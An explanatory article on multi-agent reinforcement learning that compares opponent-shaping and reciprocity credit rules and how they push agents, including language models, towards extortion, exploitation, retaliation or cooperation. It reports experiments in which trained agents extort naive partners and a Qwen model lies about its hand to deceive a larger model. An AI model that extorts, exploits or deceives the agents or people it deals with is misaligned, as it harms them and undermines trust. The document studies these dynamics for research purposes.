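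Exploration also usually declines during training, which leaves agents fewer chances to correct their estimates. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that by the end of training, their programs had rarely or never visited many combinations of prices, so the estimates for those combinations still reflected their starting values or a few early samples. The resulting responses were erratic rather than especially harsh. The programs had also never tried the more profitable ways of undercutting their partners.

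Macé and colleagues suggest that an untested punishment could also become a motive. A general desire to punish wrongdoers may be simpler for a network to learn than how to calculate when punishment is beneficial.

Developers can look for hidden punishments by forcing an attack after training, as Calvano and colleagues did with price cuts, and measuring how much harm follows and for how long. They also need to force a harmless or helpful action for comparison, because the pricing programs responded similarly to both. Even then, the test can reveal only punishments whose triggers the developers think to try.

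## Does crediting an agent for changing how others learn produce extortion or cooperation?

A naive learner gets no credit for changing how its partner learns, because the benefit arrives only in later training episodes. Opponent shaping adds this credit. The agent still trains on its own reward, but the training signal also includes what it gains by changing its partner's next update, or a long series of updates.

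Crediting an agent for changing how others learn doesn't favour fair influence over unfair influence. An agent can teach its partner to hold back by always holding back in return. It can also hold back just often enough to make holding back the partner's better option, and attack in the other rounds.

### Credit for the partner's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built this credit into the update formula. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). The method, known as LOLA, instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), the agent's return after its partner has made one naive update, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. For small updates, the change in θ₁ is approximately

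δ [ ∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁) · (∇₁∇₂V₂) ]

where δ and η are the two agents' step sizes. The first term is the ordinary credit for the agent's own reward. The second multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner's policy by how much the agent's own policy affects the partner's update.

In single rounds of the two-worker game, the second term is zero. The partner gets 1 more by attacking, whatever the worker does, so the worker can't affect the partner's update. To affect it, the worker needs a policy that responds to what the partner did before.

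Suppose the game repeats, and the worker holds back with probability a after its partner held back and b after its partner attacked. If the partner holds back in a fraction h of rounds, the worker holds back in a fraction k = ah + b(1 − h). Their average rewards per round are then

V₁ = 1 + 3h − k and V₂ = 1 + 3k − h

The partner's reward changes by 3(a − b) − 1 for each unit increase in h, so the partner learns to hold back when a − b exceeds 1/3, Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold. A naive worker would lower both a and b, because holding back reduces its own reward. LOLA also credits the worker for the partner's response. The table shows the result when a, b and h are all 0.5 and η is 0.1.

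| Effect of raising the probability of holding back | Ordinary credit | Credit for partner's update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the partner held back (a) | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| After the partner attacked (b) | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

The worker therefore learns to return restraint and punish attacks, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

But it won't necessarily stay there. Once the worker plays tit-for-tat and its partner always holds back, the ordinary credit for a is −1 and the credit for the partner's update is +0.6. The total is −0.4, so the worker starts to attack its partner occasionally. If η were 0.2, the total would be +0.2 and the worker would continue to cooperate.

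Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each player −1 per round and mutual defection gave −2. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from play, the LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 66.4% of the time and averaged −1.17.

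A LOLA agent also scored higher than a naive partner, with −1.28 against −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more. It did best with another LOLA agent, when each scored −1.04.

The basic version of LOLA requires access to the partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. In Coin Game, an agent gains a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. LOLA agents that had access to each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, this fell to about 60%.

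### When both agents expect the other to give way

A LOLA agent calculates its update as if its partner were a naive learner, an assumption that is false if the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt itself.

The mistake does little damage in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can be disastrous in Chicken. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested a version in which an agent that drives straight while the other swerves gains 1 and the other loses 1, but if they crash, each loses 100. Against a naive learner, LOLA drove straight and averaged 0.94, while the learner swerved and averaged −0.97. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 each, which corresponds to crashing in about 86% of rounds.

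LOLA can also fail in stag hunts, where neither agent gains by exploiting a cooperator. In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that LOLA agents tended to end up with payoffs of 1 each when they could have had 4 each. To address this, they let each agent learn how much weight to put on the other's payoff, which brings back a form of reward sharing.

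### How extortion works

Five years before LOLA, Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can extort the other by forcing an unequal split of the gains. The extorter needs to remember only the previous round. Its strategy fixes a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does.

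In the two-worker game, an extorter can take three times its victim's gain over mutual attack with a simple rule:

- If the partner attacked in the last round, attack.
- If the partner held back in the last round, hold back with probability 0.6.

In the earlier formulas, a is 0.6 and b is 0. If the partner holds back in a fraction h of rounds, the partner earns 1 + 0.8h and the extorter earns 1 + 2.4h. The extorter's gain above 1 is three times the partner's at every value of h.

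The partner does best by always holding back, even though the extorter still attacks in 40% of rounds. The partner then earns 1.8 per round and the extorter earns 3.4, whereas each would earn 3 if neither ever attacked. But a naive learner treats the extorter's policy as fixed, so peace isn't one of its options. Always attacking would earn it only 1, so each update moves it towards holding back.

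If the victim refuses, it loses 0.8 per round and the extorter loses 2.4. A victim that understood this might hold out until the extorter offered a better split. Press and Dyson argue that only a player with a theory of mind about its opponent can do better than giving in, and that the game then becomes one of offers and refusals.

People often give in to extortion too. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and the players knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

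However, extortion does badly against itself. If both workers use the rule above, each holds back only 60% as often as the other, so both soon stop holding back and earn 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) adds that even extorters that can recognise their opponents would lose their advantage once other strategies evolved to defeat that recognition.

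### A whole course of learning as one game

LOLA looks only one partner update ahead. Lu and colleagues proposed M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), which treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game where each move is a complete episode of the ordinary game. M-FOS chooses its agent's policy before each episode, and the partner updates as usual afterward. M-FOS trains on the agent's total reward over 100 such episodes, so a policy that lowers the agent's reward in the third episode can earn credit for what the partner does in the fiftieth.

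M-FOS can learn from the results of its partner's updates, so it doesn't need to calculate how those updates work. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, it did observe both agents' current policies. The payoffs in the table use the same scale as LOLA's, with −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.

| Partner | M-FOS | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
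| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse than it would have by always defecting. A fixed extortion strategy can't cause this, because its victim can always refuse to cooperate and get the payoff for mutual defection. M-FOS took advantage of how slowly the naive learner adapted. It played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. By the time the learner had adjusted to one policy, M-FOS was often playing the other.

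To remove this delay, Lu and colleagues paired M-FOS with a partner that could see M-FOS's next policy and play the best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and the two agents' payoffs fell close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. M-FOS had learned Press and Dyson's kind of extortion by trial and error.

The cooperative result in the last row required a different training schedule. The M-FOS agents first trained against naive learners, then increasingly against each other, and ended up playing something close to tit-for-tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise describes M-FOS as commonly exploiting naive learners if it trains on them, and as learning reciprocity if two M-FOS agents train to shape each other. Both versions get credit for influencing their partner's learning, so the difference in behavior comes from which partners they train with.

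### Credit across games played in parallel

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that earlier methods calculate this credit without accounting for the fact that learners usually update on a batch of games, not a single one. The paper's method, COALA-PG, accounts for this.

1. A naive partner plays B games in parallel, using the same policy in all of them, and then makes one update based on the whole batch.
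2. The agents play another batch, and the process repeats. The learning-aware agent's network keeps a record of play across batches, so it can respond to changes in its partner.
3. The learning-aware agent makes its own update only after the last batch.

An action in one game affects the partner's update, and the updated policy then affects every game in the next batch. COALA-PG therefore gives each action the credit

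(1/B) × (reward from the rest of that game + reward from all B games in every later batch)

Suppose an agent plays 100 parallel games. In one of them, an action lowers the agent's payoff by 1 but shifts the partner's policy slightly, which earns the agent an extra 0.03 in each of the 100 later games. If the agent credits the action only with what happens in the same line of play, the credit is −1 + 0.03 = −0.97, and the agent learns to avoid the action. COALA-PG counts the total gain of 3 across all 100 later games, so the action's credit is (−1 + 3)/100 = +0.02. The method then sums the updates from all the actions in the batch instead of averaging them, which keeps the shaping signal from vanishing even though each credit is small.

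When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same kind of network with M-FOS's formula, which gives too much weight to the current game, a mixed group of agents ended up defecting. So did a group trained with a version that ignored the parallel games. With COALA-PG, the group's learning-aware agents cooperated with each other. Crediting an agent for changing how others learn may therefore have little effect if the formula gives that credit too little weight.

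### Why a mixed group learned to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues also used exact calculations in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to find out why shaping sometimes leads to cooperation. They first trained learning-aware agents against naive learners. The agents learned to extort them, even when they started out always defecting.

They then trained two of these extorters against each other, and both became cooperative. The two-worker game shows how this can happen. An extorter with the 0.6 rule puts anyone it meets, including another extorter, in the victim's position. Each additional unit of holding back lowers an agent's payoff by 1 but makes the other hold back 0.6 more, which raises the first agent's payoff by 1.8. The net gain is 0.8, so both agents learn to hold back more. Neither can easily wear the other down, because learning-aware agents don't update between batches as naive learners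 do.

A mixed group of naive learners and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate. The naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to move away from constant defection, because they could teach a naive partner to cooperate by responding to its behaviour. The presence of other learning-aware agents made extortion unprofitable, which favoured cooperation. A group made up only of learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. None of its members updated until the end, so no agent could see another learn or receive credit for changing how it learned.

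This also helps explain LOLA's results. LOLA starts from its partner's actual policy and simulates the partner's naive updates. After one or a few updates, the simulated partner still behaves much like the real one, which resists extortion. After 20, it behaves more like an ordinary naive learner. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of simulated updates, pairs of LOLA agents stopped cooperating and did badly because each was trying to extort the other. One of the resulting policies extorted a new naive learner.

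The second test game, CleanUp-lite, measured attacks more directly. In this two-player version of Cleanup, an agent can zap the other to freeze it for several steps. COALA-PG agents shaped naive partners to zap less and clean more. The naive partners earned more on average than they did with agents trained by the other methods, though the COALA-PG agents still took advantage of them. When the training group also included other learning-aware agents, zapping fell further and the agents shared the cleaning more evenly.

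So shaping can reduce attacks while still producing an unfair arrangement. An agent that benefits when its partner cleans the river has reason to avoid fights, because a partner that is frozen or busy zapping isn't cleaning. Counting zaps would show the drop in attacks but not the unfairness.

### Inferring the partner during a game

A partner can be shaped without updating its network. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a 2026 follow-up from the same Google team, replaced the naive learners with agents that adapt within a game.

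Its agents played 100-round games, half against other learning agents and half against fixed players with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agents had to work out which kind of partner they faced from its behaviour. They trained only on their own rewards, with no special credit for changing another agent's updates, and learned to cooperate with each other.

Both parts of the set-up were necessary for cooperation. The agents ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed players, and also when they kept the fixed players but told each agent who its partner was. In either case, the agents had little reason to learn to adapt during a game, so their partners had no adaptation to influence.

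The researchers then reproduced the suggested mechanism one step at a time. They trained an agent against the fixed players until it could find a good response within a game, froze its network, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. On a scale where mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1, extorters trained with the paper's own method scored about 0.9, and those trained with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, scored about 1.25. When two extorters trained together, they moved towards cooperation, but with A2C some pairs later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed.

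Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then became more cooperative. Their cooperation was also selective, and they mostly defected if they inferred that their partner was a fixed player that didn't reciprocate. An agent trained this way may treat responsive partners well but exploit one that can't or won't retaliate.

Large language models also adapt within a conversation and train on varied data, so the researchers suggest that ordinary training with diverse partners could make them cooperative. The experiment used small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units in a single two-player game, so it is much stronger evidence for the mechanism than for this prediction about language models.

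### Language models that shape their opponents

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested shaping in language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, puts the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome into the model's prompt, whereas M-FOS would keep this information in a separate network.

Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters. They played five games in parallel, each lasting 20 rounds, and repeated this five times. The opponent updated after every 20 rounds to increase its own reward. The shaper updated only after all five repetitions, so it received credit for how the opponent had changed. After training, each pair played 100 more games.

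| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned almost the full 4 that a worker gets for attacking a peaceful partner in the two-worker game, and its opponent earned almost nothing. The shaper first reduced its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it again. It had to encourage opponents for longer if they started less cooperative, but it eventually exploited them almost as fully, earning an average of between 3.95 and 3.99.

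This outcome is more severe than extortion. An extorter leaves its victim better off than mutual attack would, which is why the victim gives in. Here the opponent earned 0.10 when it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. It presumably learned to cooperate while cooperating was still rewarding and then failed to unlearn it, possibly because a model that almost always chooses the same word rarely tries the alternative and so gets little evidence that the alternative has become better.

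In Chicken, when two naive learners played each other, one learned to drive straight and the other to swerve, but which model took which role varied between runs. The shaper drove straight early in training until its opponent learned to swerve, and then got the better role every time. Crashes were rare by the end of training.

The same method could also help both players. In a stag hunt, pairs of naive learners usually settled for the safe option and averaged 1.30 each. When one player was a shaper, both hunted the stag and averaged 3.96. Training the shaper on its own reward was enough to produce cooperation here, because it earned the most by getting its partner to cooperate.

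To get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers had to change the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its most rewarding outcome. The pair then cooperated almost all the time. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but then the stable outcome would have been for the shaper to cooperate and its opponent to defect. Group reward again falls short because the other player is still training for itself.

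These experiments used one small model, games with two possible moves, and single-token replies, so the models couldn't negotiate, explain themselves or warn each other. The experiments also paired each shaper only with a naive learner, so they don't show what two language-model shapers would do to each other.

### How far the result depends on the partners

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can exploit naive learners and still cooperate with agents like itself. Its method, DUOS, learns the rule an agent uses to update its policy. DUOS trains this rule to increase the agent's total reward over a lifetime of 100 matches against a mix of copies of itself, naive learners and simple fixed players.

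In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. To check that shaping was responsible for this, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so it had originally learned to cooperate because of how DUOS kept changing its policy, not because the final policy rewarded cooperation.

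When two DUOS agents met, they cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% at the end. This doesn't establish that credit for shaping alone can lead to both exploitation and cooperation, depending on the partner, because the credit rule also changed with the partner. When DUOS trained against a copy of itself, each agent received the average of the two agents' returns. This form of group reward would encourage cooperation even if neither agent learned anything about shaping. In the COALA-PG experiments, the agents trained on their own rewards throughout, so they provide better evidence that shaping itself can lead to cooperation.

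Lee and colleagues tested versions of M-FOS and Shaper, a simplified method introduced in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), in Chicken after training both only with naive learners. Both learned to drive straight. Against DUOS, which had trained only in the prisoner's dilemma and didn't give way, they mostly crashed. They also had the two lowest scores when playing copies of themselves. In Lu and colleagues' tests, however, M-FOS agents averaged −0.01 against each other in Chicken, close to the 0 they would get by always swerving. The two studies used different payoffs, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the difference fits the explanation that M-FOS learned to drive straight because its training partners gave way.

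Shaping therefore fosters cooperation only under certain conditions. Two naive learners usually end in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so replacing one or both with shapers can improve the outcome. LOLA's naive partner gained from this change, as did both language models in the stag hunt. But M-FOS and ShapeLLM left their naive partners worse off than mutual defection would have. In the experiments that most clearly isolate the cause, cooperation between self-interested shapers required partners that adapt as well as partners that resist extortion.

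A developer who trains all the agents together can choose such a mixture. A developer who trains a single agent to deal with other companies' systems has less reason to, because the agent gets more reward from exploiting naive learners than from cooperating with them. The Chicken results suggest that the same agent may do badly against another shaper, but its developer won't see this during training unless its partners include other shapers.

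Shaping also requires a partner that changes in response to what happens to it. ShapeLLM's method of exploitation therefore wouldn't work on a language model whose parameters stay fixed after release, unless its developer later trains it on records of its interactions with opponents. But the model could still be extorted through how it adapts within a conversation, if it remembers earlier dealings with a partner and gives way when giving way has worked before.

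## Can a credit rule make agents retaliate only when provoked?

Two agents trained on their own rewards usually learn to attack each other, agents trained on group reward learn not to hit back, and agents credited for shaping others can learn either tit-for-tat or extortion. A developer may instead want an agent that holds back until a partner harms it, retaliates, and then stops. Some credit rules are meant to train this behavior directly by making the credit for helping or harming a partner depend on what happened earlier.

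### Past treatment and present credit

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, add one term to the ordinary advantage. At step t, agent 1 trains on

A₁(t) + βγ × [ Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k) ] × A₂(t), summed over earlier steps k

A₁ and A₂ measure how much better than expected a step went for each agent, given both agents' actions. β is the weight on the new term. The sum is positive if agent 1 has recently done better than expected and negative if it has done worse.

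Duque and colleagues derive the product of past and present advantages by assuming that the partner takes an action more often when it expects a higher return from it. Agent 1 can therefore encourage agent 2 to repeat an action that helped agent 1 by making the next steps go well for agent 2, and discourage a harmful action by making them go badly. Duque and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two agents' advantages.

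Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1 and there is only one earlier step. The new term is then 0.81 × (agent 1's last advantage) × (agent 2's present advantage). An action with an advantage of 0.5 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2 gets a credit of 0.5 − 1.62 = −1.12 if agent 1's last advantage was −2, and 0.5 + 1.62 = 2.12 if it was +2. Training therefore discourages agent 1 from being kind after it has been mistreated, even when the kind action would also benefit agent 1.

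| Present action (worth to agent 1, to agent 2) | Credit after −2 | Credit after +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helps both (0.5, 1) | −1.12 | 2.12 |
| Attacks for profit (0.5, −1) | 2.12 | −1.12 |
| Punishes at a cost (−0.5, −1) | 1.12 | −2.12 |

In effect, the weight w on the other agent's reward changes during the game. It is 1.62 after the good step and −1.62 after the bad one, so the agent's objective switches between roughly group reward and roughly relative reward. Punishment that lowers the agent's own reward gets positive credit in the step where it happens, so the agent doesn't have to discover its later benefits.

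The formula also allows a form of forgiveness. If a step worth −2 is followed by one worth +2, the sum is 0.9 × 2 − 0.81 × 2 = 0.18, which is just enough to make kindness attractive again. If no good step follows, a bad first round keeps 39% of its weight nine rounds later at a discount factor of 0.9, and 69% at 0.96.

The credit rule applies only during training. Afterwards, the agent retaliates only if its network has learned to remember what its partner did and respond to it.

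### Grievances without an offender

The sum measures how well things went for an agent, but not who was responsible. Suppose an agent loses 2 through its own mistake while its partner does nothing wrong. The formula still assigns a credit of −1.12 to helping the partner, so it could teach the agent to punish others for its own failures.

The rule also measures treatment against what the agent expected. If two workers attack in every round, each attack is fully expected and every advantage is zero, so the new term disappears. Duque and colleagues prove that it vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy. They present this as a sign of stability, but it also means the term can't move agents out of permanent mutual attack. An agent also comes to expect reliable kindness, and then only its own gain counts.

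With more than two agents, the formula multiplies an agent's past advantages by the sum of all other agents' present advantages. If B attacks A, A gets credit for harming C as well as B. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) used this version in a simulation where companies and investors decide how much to spend on limiting climate change. The formula produced more total wealth than the methods it was compared with, but the simulation has no direct attacks, so the results don't show whether the agents would punish bystanders.

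### From tit-for-tat to guarding bushes

In experiments by Duque and colleagues, agents trained with Advantage Alignment played, on average over ten runs, something close to tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a bargaining game, they cooperated with each other and weren't exploited by a player that always claimed everything. Agents trained on group reward did well together but never learned to retaliate, and agents trained on their own reward exploited them.

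The results were less clear-cut in Commons Harvest, where seven agents share bushes whose apples can die out. Duque and colleagues describe what the agents learned at three values of β.

| Weight β | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ate apples as fast as possible |
| 1 | Guarded a bush, zapped agents that came to it, and ate with some restraint |
| 2 | Moved around the bushes and left some apples on each |

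At a weight of 2, the agents had the highest group return, but greedy outsiders could easily exploit them. The guards did best in tests where five copies of an agent met two greedy ones. It is doubtful that the guards were retaliating. A guard that zaps a visitor before it has taken anything is being aggressive, unless approaching the bush already counts as uncooperative. Duque and colleagues base these descriptions on watching the agents play, and don't report how many zaps came before and after a visitor took an apple.

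### Three credit rules for language models

Language models learn from human writing and often start out cooperative, so they might not need a special credit rule. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* by training models with their own reward, group reward or Advantage Alignment in three ten-round games.

- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models chose between "A" and "B", and the prompt didn't name the game.
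- In Split No-Comm, two models divided hats, books and balls. Each could see how much the other valued every item, but they couldn't talk.
- In Trust-and-Split, each model got a private rock, paper or scissors hand. The model with the winning hand valued each of ten coins at 10, and the other valued each at 1. Each sent one message before both proposed how many coins to keep.

In Trust-and-Split, if the two claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Two models that always claim everything get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they tell the truth and give all ten coins to the one that values them more, they average 50. Both players' hands and proposals become public after each round, so a model can find out that its partner lied.

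Piche and colleagues first trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on their own rewards. All of them became greedy in all three games, although in the prisoner's dilemma they initially earned more than greedy players would. In Trust-and-Split, they typically told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

The researchers compared credit rules on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using eight training runs with different random seeds. The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split.

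| First agent's training | Second agent's training | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Group reward | Group reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Own reward | Group reward | 50.6 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Group reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A greedy agent earned 50.6 against a group-reward agent but only 30.0 against an Advantage Alignment agent. A group-reward agent earned 37.1 against an Advantage Alignment agent, so greed was the worse strategy there. The Advantage Alignment agents also lost little to greedy partners.

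A developer who controls every agent would get more from group reward than from Advantage Alignment, an average of 49.9 instead of 41.6. If an agent meets either copies of itself or fixed greedy agents, these averages favour Advantage Alignment only when about half its partners are greedy. The case for Advantage Alignment is stronger when partners learn, because they can learn to exploit an agent that never retaliates.

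### Exploiting partners that had done nothing wrong

The Advantage Alignment agents also took more than their share from group-reward agents, 44.9 against 37.1. Those partners always cooperated, so this wasn't retaliation. But in two of the eight runs, Advantage Alignment failed and produced simply greedy agents. If those two treated cooperative partners the way own-reward agents did, the other six runs would average about 43.0 for the Advantage Alignment agent and 43.6 for its partner. The two failed runs could account for the whole gap in this game.

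In Split No-Comm, Advantage Alignment agents don't appear to retaliate only when provoked. They earned 134 against a partner programmed always to cooperate, which earned 102.7. Two runs failed in this game too, and removing them in the same way still leaves scores of about 131 and 114. Piche and colleagues describe the agents as partly exploitative. Two Advantage Alignment agents playing each other averaged 109.8 each, about 86% of the maximum.

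In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with a fixed cooperator. Against a fixed defector, they lost the first round and then defected. Piche and colleagues also show Trust-and-Split transcripts in which an agent claims more coins after its partner's greedy proposal and later returns to sharing. These transcripts are more direct evidence of retaliation than average rewards, but they are only examples. Counting how often agents defected before and after their partner did would show how well they distinguished being provoked from not being provoked.

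### What happens when the partner learns

Piche and colleagues then froze one player and trained the other against it on its own reward. When the frozen player was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with open weights, the much smaller Qwen model began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. Qwen sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so that it seemed to hold the winning hand, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. In one transcript, the larger model's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility of deception. The exploitation appeared in the average of three runs, and again in a single run against GPT-5 nano. Both OpenAI models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have made them easier to fool.

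When the frozen player was an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner ended up cooperating, on average over eight runs. This is the study's best evidence that the retaliation works as a deterrent, because the learner had an incentive to look for ways to exploit its partner but earned more by cooperating.

### Which part of the training mattered

Piche and colleagues made three additions to the training. They used Advantage Alignment, had agents play about half their games against earlier versions of themselves, and compared each game's result with the results of other games that had the same random deals. They removed each addition in turn, using three runs for each version of the training.

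| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between matching games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Two greedy agents would earn 1, 82.5 and 27.5. Without the Advantage Alignment term, agents became greedy in every run of every game. Because the rest of the training stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the credit rule unusually well. But the term wasn't enough by itself, because removing either of the other additions brought rewards back to the greedy level in one of the games.

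The method also depends on choosing the weight β well. Agents stayed greedy when β was too small, and when it was too large they learned to raise the new term by making their own advantages negative. The term is meant to make agents respond to harm, but it multiplies an agent's advantages by its partner's. Two negative numbers have a positive product, so an agent that has done badly gets credit for harming its partner.

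Piche and colleagues got these results only with Qwen-2.5. They tried the same settings on Olmo3 7B Instruct, and its output became malformed in all three runs. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games, where the model has to work out what counts as defection.

### Crediting the agent that caused the harm

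*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) proposes agents called Reciprocators, which measure how much a partner's action helped or hurt them. Each Reciprocator compares its expected return after the partner's actual action with the average over all the actions the partner might have taken. This is COMA's counterfactual baseline applied across agents, and it keeps a Reciprocator's own mistakes from counting against its partner.

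Each Reciprocator keeps a running balance:

new balance = old balance + partner's influence on it − its influence on the partner

The agent then receives an extra reward equal to its previous balance multiplied by its current influence on the partner. This rewards the agent for harming the partner when the balance is negative and for helping the partner when it is positive.

Suppose both workers in the two-worker game are Reciprocators and each expects the other to attack half the time. Counting only the current round, attacking has an influence of −1.5 on the other worker, and holding back has an influence of +1.5. In the first round, A attacks and B holds back.

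| | A's balance | B's balance |
|---|---|---|
| After A attacks and B holds back | +3 | −3 |
| After B attacks and A holds back | 0 | 0 |

In the second round, B gets an extra 4.5 for attacking and loses 4.5 if it holds back. A, which owes B, gets an extra 4.5 for holding back and loses 4.5 if it attacks again. If B retaliates while A holds back, both balances return to zero. Under tit-for-tat, B's retaliation would provoke another attack from A, but here it counts for both agents as repayment of A's debt.

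In Zhou and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, which used LOLA's payoffs, a Reciprocator and a naive learner averaged −1.03 and −1.06, close to the −1 that each player gets under full cooperation. M-FOS scored only slightly higher than a Reciprocator, at −0.98 against −1.06. In a coin-collecting game, pairs of Reciprocators soon learned to leave each other's coins alone. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues had also used reciprocating agents to make selfish learners behave better, in two- and five-player games, in their earlier paper *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019).

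Reciprocators still sometimes attack without provocation. When Zhou and colleagues trained one alongside a naive learner using sampled games, the Reciprocator's rate of cooperation rose and fell. According to them, as the learner became reliably cooperative, its actions matched what the Reciprocator expected, so their measured influence fell towards zero. The Reciprocator's own reward then dominated, and it began to exploit the learner. The resulting debt and the learner's return to defection eventually pushed the Reciprocator back towards cooperation.

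Zhou and colleagues update these expectations slowly, using games from many earlier episodes, so that a partner can't quickly make bad behaviour seem normal. But this only delays the problem, because an agent that judges treatment against past experience will eventually count steady kindness or steady abuse as normal.

### Fixing the response by hand

A fixed standard of cooperation avoids this. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduces an agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, that learns how to cooperate and how to defect but follows a hand-written rule for switching between them.

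1. The agent learns a cooperative policy from group reward and a defecting policy from own reward.
2. It starts by cooperating. After each of the partner's moves, it uses simulations to estimate how much the partner gained compared with the cooperative move, and adds this to a running debit.
3. If the debit passes a threshold, the agent defects for just long enough that the partner loses more than a chosen multiple of what it gained.
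4. It then clears the debit and cooperates again.

In the two-worker game, attacking a peaceful partner gains the attacker 1, and each round of mutual attack leaves it 2 worse off than peace would. The chosen multiple directly limits how harsh retaliation can be. One round of punishment is enough if the multiple is 1, and the punishment lasts two rounds if it is 3.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested their tit-for-tat agent in Coins, which has the same rewards as LOLA's Coin Game. Against this agent, a partner earned 65 by cooperating and 32 by grabbing every coin. Against an agent that always cooperated, the partner earned 68 by cooperating and 109 by grabbing every coin. A new learner trained against the tit-for-tat agent learned to cooperate. The tit-for-tat agent could still be exploited to some extent, averaging −14 against a constant defector because it returned to cooperating after every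 punishment.

### Noise, feuds and forgiveness

An agent that retaliates needs to tell a real attack from an accident. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a grim-trigger agent, which defected forever after any move that differed from its own idea of cooperation. When two of these agents played Coins together, they earned only 2 each, the same as two constant defectors, while two approximate tit-for-tat agents earned 63 each. There are many harmless ways to walk to a coin, and the grim-trigger agents treated unfamiliar ones as attacks. The tit-for-tat agents avoided this by judging a partner by what it gained rather than by its exact moves.

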